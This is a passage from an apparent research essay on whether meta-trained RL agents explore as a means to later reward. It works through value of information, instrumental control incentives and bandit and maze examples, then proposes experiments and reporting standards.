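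$$\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M_{X\not\to D})<\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M).$$

$\mathcal M$ is the decision problem, and $\mathcal V^*$ is the highest expected utility any policy can achieve in it. A variable has value of information if it would be material once the agent could observe it.

In the last episode of the maze, for instance, an agent that knows nothing does best by staying away from the goals, which earns 0. If it could see whether one goal is a treasure, it would go there 30% of the time and earn 0.3 on average. So the goal's type has value of information for that decision, while the colour of the walls has none. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent got the information or what it gave up to get it.

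Sometimes the graph is enough to rule out any value of information. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades. Their graph has high school affecting the grade but not gender affecting it, so a predictor has a use for the school but not for gender. They prove that a graph allows a variable to have value of information exactly when the variable can still be statistically linked to utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The destinations of the grey buses in Liu and colleagues' grid world fail this test because they don't affect reward.

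A further definition connects the act of exploring with its later benefit. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if its decision affects utility by way of $X$. Formally, for some alternative decision $d$, every optimal policy $\pi^*$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big],$$

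where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before deciding. $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if it acted as usual but $X$ took the value that it would have had under $d$.

In the maze, the decision is the first visit, $d$ is staying away, and $X$ is what the agent remembers after the episode. The agent visits a goal and gives up 0.4, but starts the second episode knowing only what it would have known if it had stayed away. If it plays as well as possible from there, it expects to gain 0.2, for a total of $-0.2$ instead of 0.64. The whole difference of 0.84 comes from what it remembers. Researchers could do this to a real agent by resetting its internal state after the first episode. If the visit had been only a gamble on finding a treasure at once, the reset would change nothing.

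The analysis covers a single decision, so applying it to a trial means treating the agent's later choices as a fixed part of the environment. It also describes optimal policies. An incentive is something the objective makes useful, and a trained agent may not have responded to it. Everitt and colleagues mention a finer notion, intention, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed in 2015, but they consider its definition not formal enough. Intention, too, describes what an agent following an optimal policy seeks to influence.

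Testing the training claim therefore requires comparing two training runs. In one, the goals keep their values for the whole trial. In the other, the environment redraws the values before each episode, so nothing the agent finds is useful in later episodes. If exploration develops only in the first run, then training reinforced it because of its later benefit.

### "It gave up reward, so information was a means"

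HyperX's agents are the best example for this inference. They kept climbing the mountain to see where the treasure was, even after their exploration bonus had faded. Climbing lowered their reward during training, and only walking straight to the treasure could make up for the loss, so their continued climbing is good evidence for the training claim.

Other agents give up reward to take informative actions without meeting those conditions. First-Explore's explorer gives up reward that its training never counted. An agent using Thompson sampling gives up reward because it acts on a guess about which action is best, and an imitator does so because its teacher did. An agent that valued information for its own sake would also give up reward. Giving up reward for information therefore shows that something favours the informative action, but not what that is.

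The *most* reward that an agent will give up to visit an untried goal, and how that limit changes during a trial, is more informative. Suppose an experimenter adjusts the maze's trap penalty so that an agent gives up $s$ instead of 0.4 by making the visit. Each remaining episode adds 0.3 to the expected benefit, so the best policy with $K=0$ gives up at most 0.9 in the first episode, when three remain. Raising the penalty from 1 to about 1.7 reaches that limit. The table compares the limits of four agents that haven't yet found a treasure. The curious agent considers only the current episode but gets a bonus of 0.5 for touching a goal for the first time.

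| Agent | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, K = 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Best policy, K = 3 | No limit | No limit | No limit | 0 |
| Curious agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thompson sampling | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A Thompson sampling agent visits whichever goal it guesses is a treasure, so no trap penalty is large enough to stop it from exploring. It still stays away when it guesses that every goal is a trap.

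At the original price of 0.4, the best policy with $K=0$ and the curious agent make the same visits in the first two episodes. They differ only in the third, and only if both earlier goals were traps, which happens in 49% of trials. At a price of 0.7, they differ from the first episode, because the best policy still makes its first visit and the curious agent doesn't.

### "It gave up nothing, so information was not a means"

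Passing up a good opportunity to trade immediate reward for information is good evidence that an agent doesn't treat information as a means to later reward. Four of the five RL² agents in the bandit with a sure arm never tried another arm, although later rewards could easily have made up for the loss from a first try, so they evidently didn't treat information this way. AdA's unchanged first-episode scores are much weaker evidence, because in some of its tasks the best first move is the same whatever comes later.

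Something can be a means without requiring a sacrifice. A robot that reads a recipe while the water boils gives up nothing by reading it, but may still be reading it to make dinner. Likewise, E-RL² reinforces exploration in unscored episodes only through later reward. Training can therefore reinforce exploration as a means to reward even if the agent never gave up any scored reward.

Even when information is free, an agent's choice between sources can also show whether it gathers information as a means. Suppose the agent can touch one of two goals in a free episode, and a wall will then close one of them off for the rest of the trial. The goals are equally uncertain, and neither visit lowers the score. An agent that gathers information as a means touches the goal that will stay open, whereas a curious agent has no reason to prefer that goal.

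### "It explores when exploring is free, so it values information for itself"

The best reason to take this inference seriously is that training with free episodes never discourages useless exploration. With $K=3$ in the maze, an agent that touches all three goals regardless of the results scores as well as one that stops at the first treasure, so training could produce either. An agent that learned to inspect everything might keep doing so where it serves no purpose. MetaCURE goes further and rewards the explorer directly for information, which makes information partly an end in the explorer's training, even though it is intended as a means.

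Counting the reward from every episode removes the tie, because needless visits then lower the score. So if researchers want to rule out exploration for its own sake, agents trained with $K=0$ are better subjects than agents trained with some episodes left uncounted.

Exploring in episodes where every action scores zero doesn't by itself show that an agent values information for its own sake. An agent that can use the information later has a reason to gather it, while an agent with no use for it would be indifferent. Systematic exploration therefore needs an explanation, but later reward is enough to explain it. Evidence that an agent values information for its own sake would have to come from cases where the information can't affect any later score and the agent has had the chance to learn this. Even then, the agent might be exploring out of habit. A habit should reproduce familiar movements,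 whereas curiosity should also draw the agent to new kinds of information.

### Is a Bayes-optimal explorer just maximising its objective?

One could object that a Bayes-optimal agent only maximises expected scored reward. The equation for its choices contains no term for information, so saying that it gathers information as a means seems to attribute a motive to the agent that it doesn't have.

It is true that the equation has no separate term for information, but such a term would make information an end. Information is a means here because the best policy visits an untried goal only when the result can improve later choices. Similarly, Omohundro expects his chess robot to seek tutors because it only maximises its utility function. The deflationary view is a stronger objection to the claim about the agent, since a policy can make all the right choices without representing why they are right.

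In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained recurrent networks with exactly optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Each task lasted 20 steps, and the bandit agents were trained to maximize the discounted sum of all rewards. Across ten training runs per task, the trained agents behaved almost exactly like the optimal ones.

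Only the bandit tasks are relevant to exploration, because an agent's predictions don't change what it sees next. Mikulik and colleagues compared average total reward in the bandits because several policies can be optimal there, but a rare mistake may barely change that average. In one of the bandits, each arm's success rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 20 rounds, random pulls earn 10 on average, and an agent that knew the better arm would average 13.3. An agent that gave up an expected reward of 1/6 on the last pull, for information it could never use, would lower its total by less than 2%.

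Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained agent and the optimal one. To act optimally in a bandit with win-or-lose payoffs, an agent needs to remember only how many times each arm has succeeded and failed. The researchers trained another network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states gave the same outputs. Translation worked well from the trained agent to the optimal one but was less accurate in the other direction, probably because the trained network keeps details that the optimal agent drops. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states. In the bandits, even an untrained network's states translated fairly well, since such a network tends to keep a separate trace of every history. A match between states is therefore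 weak evidence of learning unless the outputs match too.

These results suggest that a trained agent represents what it knows about the arms. To gather information as a means, it must also represent what further knowledge would be good for. An agent can act optimally in these bandits without doing that. It can look up each arm's Gittins index, a single number that combines the arm's expected payoff with the value of learning more about it, and pull the arm with the highest index. The agent doesn't have to weigh later reward itself, because whoever computed the indices already did.

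Mikulik and colleagues found that the Bayes-optimal policy is a fixed point of training, so training no longer changes an agent that has reached it. Training may have other fixed points, and always pulling the sure arm appears to be one for RL². The two findings are compatible because, in the bandit described above, neither arm looks better at the start, so the first pull gives up no expected reward. Mikulik and colleagues restrict their conclusion to cases where the network can express the optimal policy and training converges to it, and they expect harder tasks to violate one or both conditions.

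Changing the training procedure can also produce a policy that isn't Bayes-optimal. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent is neutral about risk and ambiguity, so it treats a gamble with unknown odds like one with known odds. The paper introduces forms of meta-training that make agents sensitive to both. Sensitivity to ambiguity could make an agent's choices an unreliable guide to how it values information. An agent that dislikes ambiguity might avoid an unknown arm even when the information is worth more than the expected loss, and one that likes ambiguity might pull the arm when the information is worthless.

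### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The table lists what three kinds of agent should do in tests that change how much reward an agent must give up to get information, or how useful that information is. A "means" agent values information only for the scored reward it later brings, an "end" agent also values information in itself, and a "habit" agent repeats the exploring movements it learned. The predictions assume that the agent can tell what has changed, except in tests that give no signal of the change.

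| Test | Means | End | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price until exploration stops | Stops at a price that falls towards the end of the trial | Still pays something at the end of the trial | Doesn't stop |
| Redraw the hidden values before every episode | Stops paying | Still pays | Continues |
| Offer the information in the last episode | Pays nothing | Still pays | Continues |
| Train with free episodes, test with scored ones, no signal | Pays any price | Pays any price | Continues |
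| Train with scored episodes, test with free ones, no signal | Keeps its old limits | Keeps its old limits | Continues |
| Signal that the current episode is free | Pays any price | Pays any price | No change |
| Signal that no later episode counts | Pays nothing in a scored episode | Still pays | Continues |
| Hide whether the current episode counts | Pays more if it probably doesn't | Pays more if it probably doesn't | No change |

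Swapping free and scored episodes without signaling the change to the agent can't distinguish the three. Only the training objective treats free and scored episodes differently, so an agent whose weights no longer change can't detect the swap. The swap can still show how much scored reward an agent loses by exploring as it did in free episodes.

A signal about whether the *current* episode counts can separate habit from exploration as a means or an end, because it changes how much reward the agent gives up by exploring. Separating means from end takes a signal about whether *later* episodes count, which changes how much the information can help the agent earn. Without a signal, the agent has to rely on the probability that an episode counts. Suppose the first episode of the maze has a 50% chance of counting and the other three certainly count. The best policy is then to explore if doing so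 sacrifices no more than 1.8 in reward in that first episode, twice the usual limit.

Researchers have run parts of these tests. Norman and Clune varied the payoff of the sure arm and the severity of the traps, but they trained separate agents for the two versions of the bandit. Their bandit results show how the reward given up by exploring affects learning. To test whether an agent gathers information as a means, they would need to vary that reward for one trained agent. Rentschler and Roberts made information useless by ending each task after one episode, but they measured only reward. Bauer and colleagues came close to the last-episode test when they compared AdA's first-episode scores in short and long trials, but an agent that never gave up reward for information would also score the same in both.

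First-Explore makes one of these swaps by moving an explorer from unscored training to a setting where every episode counts. Stadie and colleagues did roughly the reverse when they trained RL² on every reward and judged it by its fourth and fifth episodes. These comparisons show how much reward the agents earned, but not the most they would have given up for information. Gwern's free-play proposal includes an input that signals free steps, but it is a design rather than an experiment.

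A correct response to any of these changes is weak evidence that the agent gathers information as a means if the same change occurred in training. For example, an agent trained on trials of many lengths could learn a separate habit for each number of remaining episodes. A wrong response to a change that never occurred in training is weak evidence against the claim, because the agent may not have learned what the signal means.

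Researchers could avoid both problems in the maze by showing a single agent the trap penalty and the number of episodes left, varying both during training, and holding back some combinations for the test. An agent that weighs later reward should accept a sacrifice of up to $0.3n$ when $n$ episodes remain, even in combinations it has never seen. A network might still match this limit by interpolating between training cases, so the test should also include a rule that changes the calculation, such as a notice that any treasure will vanish after two more episodes. In the first episode, the limit should then drop from 0.9 to 0.6.

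### What a paper should report

Readers can interpret an agent's exploration only if the paper gives them the following:

- **The objective.** How many episodes make up a trial, which of them count, and what discount applies within and between episodes.
- **Every other reward in training.** This includes exploration bonuses, step charges and length penalties, and when any of them fade.
- **What the agent can observe.** Readers need to know whether it sees its rewards, how many episodes remain, and whether the current one counts.
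- **Reward in every episode from the first.** A final score leaves out whatever the agent gave up earlier.
- **The sacrifice.** Where the task allows it, researchers should compute the expected immediate reward of the chosen action and of the best-looking alternative. Otherwise they should publish the agents' histories so that others can.
- **Comparison policies.** A short-sighted agent with the same information and Thompson sampling are the most useful, along with the Bayes-optimal policy if it is computable.
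- **The range of training conditions.** Readers need to know which prices, trial lengths and signals the agent had already met before a test.
- **Results for each training run.** An average of 56.1 can come from four agents that never explored and one that did.
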